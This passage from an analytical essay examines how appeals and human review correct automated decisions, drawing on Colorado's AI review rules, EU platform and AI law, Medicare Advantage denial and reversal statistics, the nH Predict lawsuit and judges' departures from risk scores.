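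*Right-to-Override for Critical Urban Control Systems* (Mushkani, 2025) goes further and proposes letting outsiders suspend the rule itself. It covers the software that runs traffic signals, heating and electricity supply in cities. Engineers could pause this software for up to four hours, a municipal official for 72 hours, and a civic board with community members for 30 days. During the pause, the software would switch to a fallback that the city had tested in advance.

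Mushkani simulated an electricity shortage in which the ordinary software cut 5.61 times as large a share of demand for customers with medical or accessibility needs as for everyone else. With the override, the ratio fell to 0.69. The total shortfall stayed at 76.5 megawatt-hours, so other customers lost 62.3 megawatt-hours instead of 26.8. The data were synthetic, and the lower ratio follows almost directly from the design, because the paper proves that the fallback keeps the ratio below a set cap. The simulation supports the fallback but gives no evidence on whether a civic board would pause the right systems at the right time.

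### Seeming fair and being corrected

Most experiments on appeals and human intervention measure how fair people think a process is. In *Towards Effective Human Intervention in Algorithmic Decision-Making*, Yurrita, Verma and colleagues (2025) used a system Amsterdam had proposed for detecting illegal holiday rentals as their case. They interviewed 21 people who let out their homes to tourists, then showed 223 participants a scenario in which a municipality looked for illegal rentals with either software alone or software and a human. The scenarios also varied the type of model and whether its data were public.

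Participants rated the human and software together as more able and more benevolent than the software alone. An analysis not planned in advance suggested that they also thought the combination had more integrity. People who rated the decision-maker's ability and integrity higher tended to rate the process as fairer. Neither the type of model nor the source of the data had a clear effect on its own.

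Earlier results were less favourable to adding a human. Yurrita and colleagues cite two experiments in which human supervision made no significant difference to perceived fairness, whether the human supervised every decision or only those where the software had low confidence. A third, by Nagtegaal, found a benefit for simple tasks, but for complex tasks only when participants could compare the arrangements side by side. Offering an appeal may not help either. In *"At the End of the Day Facebook Does What It Wants"* (2020), Kristen Vaccaro, Sandvig and Karahalios tested several designs for appealing against content moderation, and none made the system seem fairer than having no appeal.

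Participants in the Delft experiment faced no real penalty, and the human in the scenario corrected no countable errors, so the results don't show whether an appeal would get a dismissed employee his job back. The ratings also seem to depend partly on opinions about the rule, since the researchers found signs that participants who agreed with the rental policy rated the process more favorably. A retailer could raise such ratings by publicizing that a personnel officer reviews its decisions, even if she approved every file after only a minute.

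An experiment on outcomes would have to assign real appeals at random to different procedures, then have experts who did not know the results judge which appeals deserved to succeed. Until someone runs such an experiment, the better evidence on whether humans correct errors comes from settings such as the bail courts and the Allegheny hotline. Reviewers there acted before anyone had appealed, however, and an appellant may bring information that they never saw.

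### Colorado's right to a review

Colorado's *Senate Bill 26-189* replaced the state's 2024 AI law in May 2026 and applies to decisions made from 1 January 2027. It covers employment, education, housing, lending, insurance, healthcare and essential government services. But organisations subject to the federal health privacy law, including health insurers, are mostly exempt except as employers, so the hip patient's family could not use it. According to Mondaq's *Colorado’s Interim Draft ADMT Rules* (2026), the state's Department of Law considers state and local governments to be outside the Act too.

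The rights arise only if software "materially influenced" the decision. The attorney general adopted rules on this in November 2026, and *Human in the Loop Just Became a Burden of Proof* (Staney, 2026) quotes them. The rules presume such influence if the decision-maker saw a score or recommendation about the person. An employer can rebut the presumption with evidence that the decision-maker analysed substantial other information and had the time, authority and expertise to do so. The retailer would struggle to show this for an officer who approves 60 files an hour.

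#### What the man would learn

A deployer must announce in advance that it uses such software, though a prominent public notice is enough. Within 30 days of an adverse decision, it must describe the software's role and explain how to request more information. The Act doesn't clearly require the deployer to give reasons for the result. The attorney general's October draft of the rules required the principal reasons, any score used and the data behind it, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado’s AI Rules Come Into Focus* (2026). Under that draft, the man would have learned about the 12 late arrivals.

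He may still not find out where the data came from, because the deployer has to name the sources only to the extent that the vendor has supplied that information. Vendors must give deployers what they need for these notices, but a vendor that withholds something only has to tell the deployer that it has done so.

The man can correct false clock-in times, but the Act does not require the correction of "opinions, predictions, scores, or protected evaluations". Correcting the times therefore doesn't undo the dismissal, and he still needs the retailer to reconsider it.

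#### How much review is "commercially reasonable"

The Act gives him an opportunity for "meaningful human review". The reviewer must be trained, have authority to change the decision, consider the available relevant primary evidence, and not default to the software's output. This is close to what the man needs, but the deployer has to offer it only "to the extent commercially reasonable".

Those words could remove most of the right or very little of it, depending on whose costs and benefits count. Suppose a review costs the retailer $100, a wrongful dismissal costs an employee $10,000, and 2% of the dismissals under review are wrong. If the reviewer catches every error, each review saves employees an average of $200. That is more than the review costs, but the retailer would see only the expense if it counted just its own accounts.

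Under Colorado's adopted rules, the factors for deciding whether a review is reasonable include harm to the consumer as well as the cost of review, technical feasibility and the availability of qualified staff, according to the National Law Review's *Colorado Adopts AI Rules Covering Loan Servicing and Debt Collection* (2026). A deployer that refuses a review must support its refusal with specific evidence. The first draft, from August, also presumed that review was reasonable where the harm was a severe and irreversible denial of a basic human need (Duane Morris, 2026).

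The August draft proposed that a deployer confirm a request within 10 days and complete the review within 45, and Staney reports that the adopted rules set the same limits. Suppose an applicant receives her rejection notice on day 30, asks for more information at once and waits the permitted 15 days. If she then requests a review, she may not get an answer until day 90. She can save time by requesting the review immediately, but then she has to argue her case without the information. The August draft would have suspended the adverse outcome during the review "where possible". An employer can keep a dismissed worker on the payroll for 45 days, but it will be reluctant to hold a vacancy open that long for a rejected applicant.

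To keep reviewers independent, the August draft asked that, "whenever feasible", the reviewer be someone who had not made the original decision and was not a subordinate of the person who had. It also barred management from steering the reviewer or retaliating. The October draft allowed reviewers from inside or outside the organisation, and the deployer chooses them in either case.

#### Objections and enforcement

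The CCIA (2026), a trade association of technology companies, objected that a right to review for routine decisions would leave staff less time for people who had lost a job. The objection is reasonable if reviewers' hours are fixed. If reviewers spend 50 hours a week on 100 appeals, each appeal gets 30 minutes, and adding 900 appeals about trivial matters would cut that to three minutes. But the Act already excludes low-stakes routine decisions, and a deployer could also sort appeals by seriousness, so the objection bears more on which decisions the right should cover than on whether it should exist.

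In *Comments on the Interim Draft Rules Implementing the Automated Decision-Making Technology Act*, written for the US Chamber of Commerce, Crenshaw (2026) said the state had published no quantitative analysis of compliance costs. He asked for at least 12 months between the final rules and the start of the duties. He also objected that the attorney general's promise to concentrate on "egregious and intentional violations" would not bind later decisions. Employees have cause to dislike the promise too, because an employer that loses review requests through carelessness falls outside that focus.

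If the retailer ignores the man's request, the Act gives him no new right to sue. Only the attorney general can enforce these rights, and must usually give the deployer 60 days to fix a violation, if it can be fixed, before taking action. The legislature budgeted $46,190 for this work in the first year, assuming it would require an extra 0.4 of a full-time employee. The attorney general can penalise a deployer that offers no reviews but cannot realistically hear individuals' appeals.

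The start date is also uncertain. In early December 2026 the rules had been adopted but were not yet final, because they still had to be published and then wait a further 20 days. Elon Musk's company xAI is also challenging the Act in federal court. According to Moore & Van Allen's *Colorado ADMT Act Update* (2026), xAI had 28 days from the adoption of the rules to ask for an injunction, and the attorney general cannot enforce the Act until 14 days after the court rules on that request.

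### European rights to an explanation and a review

The EU's Platform Work Directive, adopted in 2024, gives app-based workers more protection than Colorado gives employees. It covers genuinely self-employed couriers and drivers as well as employees. A human must take any decision to restrict, suspend or end a worker's account. The platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect and provide a contact person who can discuss it with the worker. If the worker asks for a review, the platform must reply in writing within two weeks.

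The Directive also requires a platform to rectify a decision that infringed a worker's rights or, if it can't, to offer compensation. The platform must then take steps to avoid such decisions in future, which may mean changing the software or no longer using it. A platform that reinstated one courier but left a faulty fraud detector running would break this duty even if nobody else complained.

Member states had until 2 December 2026 to turn the Directive into national law. A courier in a country that missed the deadline generally cannot rely on the Directive directly against a private company. Under the Directive, the platform still reviews its own decision, although the worker can go to court.

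Article 86 of the EU's AI Act lets a person obtain from the deployer a clear explanation of the role a high-risk AI system played in a decision, and of the decision's main elements. This right covers decisions with legal or similarly significant effects that the person considers harmful to their health, safety or fundamental rights. Separately, Article 85 lets anyone complain about a suspected breach of the Act to a market surveillance authority, the national regulator for products such as AI systems.

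Neither article entitles the person to a new decision. The dismissed man could use Article 86 to learn about the 12 late arrivals and Article 85 to report a badly supervised system, but he would still be out of work. The explanation is useful mainly as evidence for a claim under another law, such as the GDPR or national employment law. The complaint could lead to a correction for everyone at the retailer, but the authority doesn't have to decide his case.

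### Appeals inside and outside the platform

The EU's Digital Services Act lets users appeal both to the platform and outside it when an online platform restricts their posts or accounts. The smallest companies are exempt. Under Article 20, users have at least six months to complain to the platform for free. Qualified staff must supervise the decisions on these complaints, and the platform may not make them solely by automated means.

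Under Article 21, the user can take the dispute to an out-of-court body that a national regulator has certified as independent and expert. The platform has to cooperate in good faith, but it can reject the body's decision. The user can still go to court.

The table sets both routes beside Colorado's review.

| | Colorado's review | Internal complaint (Article 20) | Out-of-court body (Article 21) |
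|---|---|---|---|
| Who pays | The deployer | The platform | Mostly the platform; the user pays nothing or a nominal fee |
| Who chooses the reviewer | The deployer | The platform | The user, among certified bodies |
| Force of the result | The reviewer can change the decision | The platform must reverse a decision if the complaint shows good grounds | Not binding |
| Evidence | The deployer's files and what the person sends | The platform's records and the complaint | What the two sides send |
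| Time limit | 45 days | "Timely", with no fixed number of days | Usually 90 days, and up to 180 for very complex disputes |

A platform's internal reviewer has the records and can restore a post at once, but works for the company that removed it. An outside reviewer doesn't work for that company, but has to ask it for the evidence and then ask it to comply with the decision. Appeals Centre Europe, a certified body in Dublin, has issued default decisions in the user's favour when a platform does not supply the disputed content. This gives platforms a weak reason to cooperate, since they can ignore default decisions too.

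These bodies reviewed more than 1,800 disputes about Facebook, Instagram and TikTok in the first half of 2025, according to the European Commission. They overturned the platform's decision in 52% of the cases they closed. This figure counts rulings, so it does not show how many posts or accounts the platforms restored.

### What independence buys and what it costs

The main argument for independent appeal is that someone outside the organisation can find an error without risking their career. An internal reviewer who finds one may have to embarrass a colleague, cost the employer money or admit that expensive software does not work. The immigration officers' behaviour supports this argument, since they rarely released people against a recommendation when their superiors were unlikely to back them.

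An independent reviewer does not help much if it misses the error or the deployer ignores its ruling. Suppose internal reviewers recognise 90% of wrong decisions, because they have the full file, but feel free to reverse only 40% of those, so they correct 36% of the errors. An outside body that recognises 70% and always rules accordingly corrects 56% if the deployer obeys four rulings in five. If the deployer obeys fewer than about 51% of the rulings, the internal reviewers do better. If a law made the rulings binding, the outside body would correct 70% of the errors, and if the law also gave it the full file, it might correct 90%.

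Cost can still determine which kind of review is better. Suppose internal review costs $50 per appeal and outside review costs $300, and 200 of 1,000 appeals concern wrong decisions. Internal review corrects 72 errors for $50,000, while outside review corrects 112 for $300,000. The additional 40 corrections cost $6,250 each, which is reasonable when someone's livelihood is at stake but too much to restore a holiday photograph.

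Internal review, followed by outside review for people whose appeals fail, would correct about 144 of the 200 errors if everyone persisted and the outside body did equally well on the remaining cases. But each stage adds time. Waiting up to 90 days on top of 45 is bearable for someone disputing a deleted video, though a correction that late may be useless to someone who has lost a home.

Review bodies funded by fees also need cases, so they have reason to please the side that chooses them. Under Article 21 of the Digital Services Act, the user chooses the body and the platform pays, so a body known for siding with users could attract more cases. If the retailer chose an outside reviewer for its employees' appeals, the reviewer would risk losing the contract by reinstating too many employees. The Act forbids linking reviewers' pay to the outcome and limits the fees charged to platforms to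 the body's costs. These rules prevent a bonus for each reversal, but the body's income still depends on the number of cases.

Start-up funding can also raise doubts about a body's independence. Appeals Centre Europe, which often reviews Meta's decisions, began with a grant from the Meta-funded trust that finances Meta's Oversight Board. The grant does not show bias towards Meta, but a publicly funded body would not face those doubts. Assigning disputes to certified bodies at random would remove their need to attract either side, but users could no longer choose a body that knows their language or the subject of the dispute.

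### An appeal to a second model

Suppose the retailer sends the man's appeal to a second model from the same vendor as the first. The second model processes his letter and personnel file and returns an answer with reasons within a minute. If the retailer lets it reinstate people automatically, it has more authority than a human reviewer whose manager reverses every change. It could do better than a bad human appeal on several of the steps, including meeting the deadline.

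A second model that reviews appeals may repeat the first model's mistakes. If it detects 90% of errors and its own mistakes are unrelated to the first model's, it corrects 90 of 100 wrong results that are appealed. But the two models may share training data, the vendor's assumptions about attendance, and the retailer's clock-in records. If a shared flaw explains 70 of the 100 errors and the second model repeats them all, it corrects only 27, which is 90% of the other 30. A human who recognised 70% of all the errors would correct 70. The second model would beat that human only if fewer than about 22 of the 100 errors came from a shared flaw.

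Buying the second model from another vendor would remove some of the shared flaws, along with the first vendor's interest in not exposing a defect in its own product. But the card reader would still be faulty, so any model or independent human who looked only at the clock-in records would still count 12 late arrivals. Checking the till records would help more than changing vendors, provided that the reviewer gave them proper weight.

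The law mostly bars a second model from making the final decision. Staney reports that under Colorado's adopted rules, AI "may not assist" in the human review. The Digital Services Act allows software to help with complaints but not to decide them alone. The Platform Work Directive requires a human to decide whether a worker loses an account. Article 22 of the GDPR sometimes entitles people to human intervention, which another model cannot provide.

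A retailer could still gain from the model's speed by letting it grant appeals but never refuse them. If the model granted the man's appeal based on the till records, he would be back at work the same day. Otherwise, a person would read the file without seeing the model's assessment. The retailer would bear the loss from wrongly granted appeals, and it could check a sample of them. Colorado's ban might prevent this arrangement if reversing a decision before any review begins counts as part of the review.

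## Who appeals, and what reversal rates show

Even a well-designed appeals process helps only the people who use it. Medicare Advantage, the US programme in which private insurers provide public health cover for older and disabled people, has unusually full records of how often people appeal. For many services, its insurers require prior authorisation, deciding whether to pay before the patient receives the care. The patient or the doctor can appeal against a refusal.

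Medicare Advantage insurers wholly or partly denied 4.1 million prior authorisation requests in 2024, 7.7% of the total, according to *Medicare Advantage Insurers Made Nearly 53 Million Prior Authorization Determinations in 2024* (2026) by KFF, a health-policy research organisation. Patients and doctors appealed 11.5% of those denials, and 80.7% of the appeals succeeded at least partly. These figures cover all prior authorisation denials, whether or not software was involved.

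### From a reversal rate to an error rate

In 2024, people appealed about 11.5% of denials. Insurers reversed 80.7% of the appealed denials, or about 9.3% of all denials.

The 9.3% and 80.7% figures measure how often denials were reversed, not how often they were wrong. Even if every reversal marks a wrongful denial and every failed appeal a correct one, the share of denials that were wrongful could be anywhere from 9.3%, if the 885 denials that nobody appealed were all correct, to 97.8%, if they were all wrong.

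The answer depends on who chooses to appeal. Each row of this table would produce the 2024 figures.

| Share of all denials that are wrongful | Share of wrongful denials that people appeal | Share of correct denials that people appeal |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 93% | 2.5% |
| 30% | 31% | 3.2% |
| 80.7% | 11.5% | 11.5% |
| 95% | 9.8% | 44% |

Treating the reversal rate as an error rate assumes that people with good and bad cases are equally likely to appeal. Doctors have more reason to appeal when they know the patient's file is strong, which suggests that the share of all denials that were wrong is below 80.7%. But the patients who most need the care may be the least able to appeal, which would push that share up.

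The trend since 2019 suggests that some people who still don't appeal probably have good cases too. People appealed 7.5% of denials that year, or 40 fewer per 1,000 than in 2024, and insurers reversed more than 80% of appealed denials in every year between. Even if insurers reversed as many as 90% in 2019, about 63% of the additional 40 appeals must have succeeded. However, the denials themselves may also have changed over those five years.

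A more direct method is to check a random sample of denials, appealed or not. In a 2022 report, the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services checked 250 prior authorisation denials from one week in June 2019 and found that 13% of the denied requests met Medicare's coverage rules. Since people appealed 7.5% of denials in 2019, appeals can have corrected at most about 58% of the wrongful ones. The sample is small and old, but it is better evidence of the error rate than any reversal rate.

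### Reversals that rest on new documents

KFF points out that an insurer may reverse a denial because the original request lacked a document. In the case of the hip patient whose insurer agreed to pay for 14 days instead of 21, the nurse had no reason to add a week if the doctor's first request gave only her age and diagnosis. If the doctor then writes that she lives on the third floor without a lift, and the insurer pays for the extra week, the nurse judged the original request correctly even though the patient needed the longer stay.

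If half of the 93 reversals per 1,000 denials rested on new documents, an assessment of the reviewers' judgment should exclude them, which would lower the minimum share of wrongful denials from 9.3% to about 4.6%. Those reversals still belong in a count of patients who waited for care they needed. The insurer also has some control over missing documents, because it designs the request form and can phone the doctor before refusing.

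### Why 67% in 2025 does not mean a fall

Under a new federal rule, insurers had to publish their own prior authorisation figures for 2025. KFF's *Prior Authorization Metrics Provide New Insights into Insurer Practices, but Gaps Remain* (2026) puts the reversal rate in Medicare Advantage at 67%. It would be a mistake to conclude that appeals had become less successful, because the two sets of figures differ in several ways:

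- The 2025 rate leaves out urgent requests, for which insurers did not have to report appeals.
- It comes from six large insurers with 69% of the programme's members.
- Federal guidance says it should include every level of appeal, while the 2024 rate covers only appeals to the insurer. The guidance seems to date from early 2026, so insurers may not all have counted in the same way.
- Insurers could publish percentages without the number of appeals, so KFF weighted each insurer by its membership.

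The weighting alone could produce a gap this large. If two insurers have equal membership, and one reverses 90% of 900 appealed denials while the other reverses 40% of 100, together they reverse 850 out of 1,000, or 85%, but the average weighted by membership is 65%. Real insurers differ about as much, with Centene reversing more than 90% in 2025 and Kaiser Permanente 40%. Kaiser's members appealed only 1.6% of their denials in 2024, so Kaiser adds few appeals to the national total, but its full membership counts in the 2025 average.

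Reversal rates are also hard to compare between programmes. In 2025 insurers reversed 47% of appealed denials in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in the federal marketplace for individual insurance. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds its own denial, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer, unlike in the other two programmes. The inspector general has suggested that this leads Medicare Advantage insurers to study appeals more closely. If so, part of their higher reversal rate reflects closer review of appeals rather than worse initial decisions.

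Denial rates can also mislead. UnitedHealth refused 12.8% of requests in 2024 and Humana 5.8%, but Humana received 2.2 requests per member and UnitedHealth 1.0, so both refused about 13 requests for every 100 members.

### What a denial is worth to the insurer

Medicare pays a Medicare Advantage plan the same amount each month however much care its members use, as the Medicare Rights Center, an advocacy group, explains. The plan therefore keeps the cost of any care it refuses, unless an appeal succeeds. If the care costs *v*, people appeal a share *a* of denials, a share *r* of appeals succeed, and each appeal costs the insurer *k* to handle, a denial saves on average

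*v(1 − a·r) − a·k*

With the 2024 rates and invented costs of $1,000 for the care and $100 for an appeal, the insurer saves an average of about $896 per denial, even though it loses four in five appeals.

The appeal rate has more room to change this result than the reversal rate. If insurers reversed every appealed denial, the saving would fall only to about $874. If twice as many people appealed, it would fall to $791. Even if everyone appealed, the insurer would still save $93 per denial, because about a fifth of the appeals would fail. (The formula treats partial reversals as full ones, so it slightly understates the savings.)

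It also leaves out costs that could make denials unprofitable. A patient who goes home too early may fall and return to hospital, usually at the insurer's expense. If that costs $15,000, a six-percentage-point increase in the chance of it happening cancels the $896. Regulators can also impose penalties, and members can move to another plan. But doctors who expect a refusal may stop requesting care, which saves the insurer money without a denial that anyone could appeal.

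An insurer saves the same amount whether a denial is right or wrong, so it has little financial reason to look for its own mistakes. This doesn't prove that any insurer refuses care on purpose. HealthDay's *UnitedHealth, Humana And CVS Denied Post-Hospital Care* (2026) reports that for-profit plans refused requests for long-term hospital and rehabilitation care more often than non-profit plans did. Federal investigators thought financial incentives might play a role, but the plans may also differ in how ill their members are.

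### The nH Predict lawsuit

The estate of Gene Lokken, along with other patients or their families, is suing UnitedHealth Group and its subsidiary naviHealth in federal court in Minnesota, accusing UnitedHealth of relying on how rarely people appeal. Lokken, a 91-year-old from Wisconsin, broke his leg and ankle in 2022. UnitedHealthcare paid for about 19 days of rehabilitation, and his family paid for nearly a year more until he died, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered, a newsletter critical of insurers. NaviHealth's software, nH Predict, predicts how many days of care a patient will need by comparing the patient with about six million others in a database.

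The plaintiffs allege that UnitedHealth let the software decide in place of doctors. They say the company knew the software was inaccurate, because more than 90% of appealed claim denials were reversed, and knew that only about 0.2% of patients would appeal. The 90% covers only appealed denials, though people online have since quoted it as the software's error rate. If patients appealed 0.2% of denials and 90% of those were reversed, appeals overturned 0.18% of all denials, and the share that were wrongful could be anything from 0.18% to 99.98%. The 0.2% is also far below the 11.5% that KFF reports for Medicare Advantage, so it may be a share of something else, such as members instead of denials.

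NaviHealth also allegedly set a target for 2023 of keeping stays within 1% of the predicted length, and threatened to discipline staff who missed it. For a predicted stay of 14 days, 1% is less than three and a half hours. If naviHealth applied the target to each patient, staff could hardly depart from the prediction. If it applied the target to an average, a nurse could give the hip patient seven more days, but only if other patients went home sooner.

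UnitedHealth Group's *Defendants' Memorandum in Opposition to Plaintiffs' Motion to Compel Discovery Responses* (2026) calls nH Predict a "care support tool". It says care coordinators, such as nurses and physical therapists, may approve care but not refuse it. If they can't tell whether Medicare covers the care, a physician reviews the patient's records and decides. NaviHealth employs about 2,000 coordinators and 122 of these physicians.

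On this account, a doctor has formal authority over every denial, but coordinators choose which cases the doctors see. The alleged target would affect real authority because a coordinator who must keep to the prediction has a reason to refer a patient as the 14th day approaches.

#### What the court has decided

In the U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Memorandum Opinion and Order* (2025), Judge John Tunheim dismissed five of the seven claims because federal Medicare law displaces them. The two surviving claims rest on UnitedHealth's policy documents, in which the company said that "clinical services staff" and "physicians" made the decisions.

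Patients normally have to complete Medicare's four levels of appeal before they can sue, and none of the plaintiffs had. Tunheim excused them, partly because they also alleged that UnitedHealth issued a new denial whenever a patient won an appeal, and paid the few claims that reached the final stages, so that nobody could get a final decision to take to court. He had to treat both allegations as true at that stage of the case.

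A high reversal rate would do little for patients if insurers denied their care repeatedly. Suppose that after each denial, 60% of the affected families appeal and 90% of those win. Then 54% of families overcome one denial, but only 16% overcome three in a row. Each appeal won still counts as a success in the insurer's statistics, even if the family fails to overcome a later denial.

The U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota's *Order on Motion to Compel Discovery* (2026) requires UnitedHealth to hand over documents on how nH Predict works and whether its designers meant it to replace doctors' decisions. The company must also produce records on how it evaluated, paid and disciplined the coordinators, and on the savings it expected in post-acute care when it bought naviHealth, but it does not have to produce the source code. The order cites a Senate investigation which found that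 UnitedHealth's denial rate for care after a hospital stay more than doubled once it began using naviHealth and nH Predict. The company started using naviHealth's staff and software at the same time, so the increase can't be attributed to the software alone.

The court has not yet decided whether nH Predict makes coverage decisions. On 1 September 2026 it allowed UnitedHealth to amend its answer to the complaint and extended the plaintiffs' deadline for naming experts to 14 October (U.S. District Court for the District of Minnesota, *Scheduling Order*, 2026). The timetable set in May would have the case ready for trial around 6 December 2027 (Elkins, *Scheduling Order*, 2026), but in September the court asked for proposals to extend other deadlines.

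### Where the nursing-home figures come from

Accounts of the lawsuit often add that insurers reversed 95% of appealed nursing-home denials, or 97% where naviHealth had made the decision. Both figures come from the HHS Office of Inspector General's *Medicare Advantage Organizations Overturned Nearly All Appealed Prior Authorization Denials* (2026). The report covers requests made to 19 insurers in June 2024 for admission to skilled nursing facilities, which provide short-term nursing and therapy after a hospital stay. These insurers had about 86% of Medicare Advantage members, according to PALTmed's *OIG Report Finds Medicare Advantage Plans Overturned 95% Appealed SNF Admission Denials* (2026).

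The insurers denied 12% of the requests, and patients and doctors appealed 18% of the denials. Appeals reversed 17.1% of all denials and failed to reverse 0.9%. On the same assumptions as before, between 17.1% and 99.1% of the denials were wrongful. NaviHealth handled half of all requests and denied 14% of those, compared with 11% for insurers that decided requests themselves and 9% for other contractors.

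The 97% figure covers only patients asking to enter a facility, whereas Lokken was already in one when UnitedHealth stopped paying. About 460 of naviHealth's coordinators handle requests for admission and 1,500 review continuing stays, so the inspector general's figures leave out the work that most of them do. The figures also don't show which denials involved software.

High reversal rates suggest that something was wrong with the first decisions. At UnitedHealthcare, the reversal rate for these denials was 99.7%, according to HEALTH CARE un-covered's *Federal Fraud Watchdog Documents How Medicare Advantage Fails People*. Either the first reviewers regularly lacked documents that the appeal reviewers received, or the two groups applied different standards. An insurer could find out which by comparing the files, and then correct the first decisions for people who never appeal.

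The insurers or services with the highest reversal rates are not necessarily the strictest. In a companion report, the inspector general found that the same 19 insurers refused 65% of requests for long-term hospitals and 54% for rehabilitation hospitals, but reversed only 36% and 43% of those denials on appeal. Patients usually wait in hospital for five or six days while an appeal is decided, according to HealthDay, which also reports that the investigators could not tell how many of the denials were improper. TechTarget's *Top Medicare Advantage plans deny up to 80% of rehab requests* reports that the inspector general plans to examine a sample of case files. That review could show how often insurers refuse care they should cover.

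### Who does not appeal

In his 1974 article *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead*, the legal scholar Marc Galanter contrasted "repeat players", who have many similar disputes, with "one-shotters", who have only one. An insurer is a repeat player. It knows the procedure, employs specialists and can withstand losing individual cases. It can also settle the cases that might produce an unwelcome precedent and fight the others. UnitedHealth's alleged practice of paying claims that reach the final stages would closely fit this pattern. The hip patient's daughter needs only seven more days of care for her parent, so she has little reason to refuse the money and hold out for a ruling that would help other families.

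Hospitals and doctors are repeat players too, and they can appeal for their patients. A hospital that needs the bed has its own reason to appeal a nursing-facility denial. This may help explain why people appeal 18% of those denials but only 11.5% of all denials. A patient whose doctor has no staff for appeals has to rely on herself or her family.

Pamela Herd and Donald Moynihan describe what that involves in their book *Administrative Burden* (2018). They divide the burden of dealing with an official process into three kinds of cost:

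- Learning costs: the daughter has to find out that her mother can appeal, and to whom.
- Compliance costs: she has to fill in the form and get a letter from the doctor before the deadline.
- Psychological costs: she has to argue with an insurer while she is worried about her mother.

They argue that these costs fall hardest on people with little money, education or good health, and that policymakers sometimes impose them deliberately. The hip patient has a daughter to write for her, but a patient who is just as ill and has no family faces the same form and deadline.

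People may also give up because they underestimate their chances. Suppose the seven days cost $2,800 and appealing costs the daughter a day's pay, $200. The appeal is worth making if her chance of success is above about 7%, but she won't try if she believes insurers never change their minds. Telling her the national reversal rate, 80.7%, would help, although her own chance may be lower if the people who appealed had stronger cases.

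Medicare's data cannot show which patients give up, because insurers report totals for each contract and nothing about the individuals.

### Appeals written with AI

Language models can reduce the compliance costs. Fight Health Insurance, a free service that the software engineer Holden Karau launched in 2024, drafts appeals against insurers' denials, and a general chatbot can do much the same. Within minutes, the daughter could have a letter that cites the relevant coverage rule. She would still have to know that she could appeal, and the doctor would still have to supply the fact about the stairs.

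The published figures do not yet show an effect. People appealed 11.7% of Medicare Advantage denials in 2023 and 11.5% in 2024, but most of the insurers' reports for 2025 omit the number of appeals received. A proposed federal rule would require insurers to report that number. A bill in Congress would make Medicare Advantage plans report how many requests they approve or refuse using technology such as AI.

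If AI raised the appeal rate to 50% and the reversal rate stayed at 80.7%, the insurer's average saving from a $1,000 denial would fall from $896 to about $547. The reversal rate would probably fall too, because patients could use a chatbot to appeal weak cases as easily as strong ones. If it fell to 50%, the average saving would be $700, and insurers would reverse 250 of every 1,000 denials, up from 93. Appeals could therefore help far more patients even with a lower reversal rate.

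Insurers could use their own software to read the letters, but cheaper handling would recover little of the lost savings. Cutting the cost of an appeal from $100 to $10 would raise savings only from $547 to $592. An insurer would gain more by winning a larger share of appeals, for instance by demanding more documents or having a model draft detailed rebuttals. It could also avoid some appeals by approving strong requests at once.

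A group of insurers pledged in June 2025 to expand real-time approvals by 2027, and KFF thinks AI is partly responsible for typical response times of about a day. No evidence links the pledge to AI-written appeals, and public anger over denials is at least as likely a cause. Medicare is also testing AI in prior authorisation through its WISeR pilot. Instant approval would help patients whose requests fit the form, but the hip patient would still need someone to read her doctor's letter.

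## How exceptions decide who gains and who loses

If somebody reads the hip patient's letter and grants her another seven days, the insurer pays about $2,800 more. If nobody reads it, her family pays for the week or she goes home to three flights of stairs. An exception of this kind moves a cost from one party to another, and so does an override or a successful appeal. That suggests an argument about where conflicts over automated decisions end up:

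1. Automation settles the routine cases.
2. In the cases left over, people dispute the rule or somebody stands to lose heavily from it.
3. Whoever controls the exceptions decides who bears that loss.
4. The groups affected will therefore compete for access to exceptions.

### Objections to the argument

When software decides a case and nobody appeals, the case is settled only in the sense that the organisation spends no more time on it. Patients and doctors leave almost nine in ten Medicare Advantage denials unappealed, and some of those patients probably had good cases.

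The second premise does not account for plain mistakes. When the insurer's clerk changes a patient's age from 47 to 74, she is not taking sides, and many of the cases that software sets aside have only a missing form or a mistyped number. But somebody still has to prove the mistake and wait for the correction. The broken card reader at the retailer's staff entrance caused a data error, and the man dismissed because of it bore the whole loss. Data errors weaken the premise most where an organisation corrects them quickly at its own expense.

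The most serious objection is to the third premise. The rule may affect who gains and who loses far more than the exceptions do. Suppose a day of rehabilitation costs $400 and the insurer handles 1,000 requests. If nurses grant seven extra days in 78 of them, the exceptions move $218,400 from the insurer to patients. Adding one day to every approved stay would move $400,000. A patients' group with limited time should then lobby over the formula rather than the nurses' exceptions.

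Real rules also involve choices about who should gain, and Kentucky and New York City made theirs before any judge saw a case. Albright describes Kentucky's cut-off for lenient bail as a value judgement by the state. The New York City Criminal Justice Agency says the city designed its current release tool to reduce detention and racial disparities while keeping court attendance high.

The fourth premise assumes that people know about the exceptions and can organise to get them, but often they don't or can't. Exceptions can also reduce open conflict. If an organisation quietly exempts its most influential critics, they lose their reason to campaign against the rule, which still applies to everyone else.

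One way to test the argument is to compare the outcomes a rule would have produced by itself with the outcomes once people could depart from it. Research on judges allows something close to this comparison.

### Virginia's judges and the young

In the early 2000s Virginia began scoring the risk that people convicted of nonviolent felonies would reoffend, and recommended that judges divert those with low scores from jail or prison. Young defendants get higher risk scores because age is one of the best predictors of reoffending. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessment in the Hands of Humans*, Stevenson and Doleac (2019) found that judges diverted defendants under 23 more often than older ones with the same score and the same sentence under the state's guidelines. The difference was six to seven percentage points, which is large for the higher-risk group, of whom judges diverted only 16% overall.

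Stevenson and Doleac also simulated what would have happened if judges had followed every recommendation. The tool would have raised young defendants' chance of incarceration by 15 percentage points relative to older defendants. It actually rose by about four points, so the judges' departures from the recommendations removed roughly 11. For age, the exceptions largely determined who gained and who lost, which is consistent with the argument.

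The judges' discretion left other people worse off. Judges diverted fewer than half of the defendants the tool recommended for diversion. In the published version of their paper, Stevenson and Doleac (2024) conclude that strictly following the tool would have reduced incarceration overall but lengthened sentences for the young. Many of those who would have gained were presumably older, low-risk defendants whom judges jailed against the tool's recommendation.

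The judges may have departed from the tool's risk score because they knew something about a defendant's risk that it missed. To check, Stevenson and Doleac built a second risk score from a wider set of court records, and found that it did not predict when judges would depart from the first. This is evidence against the judges having used extra information from those records, but they could still have used information that neither score contained, such as seeing that a defendant's family had come to court to support him.

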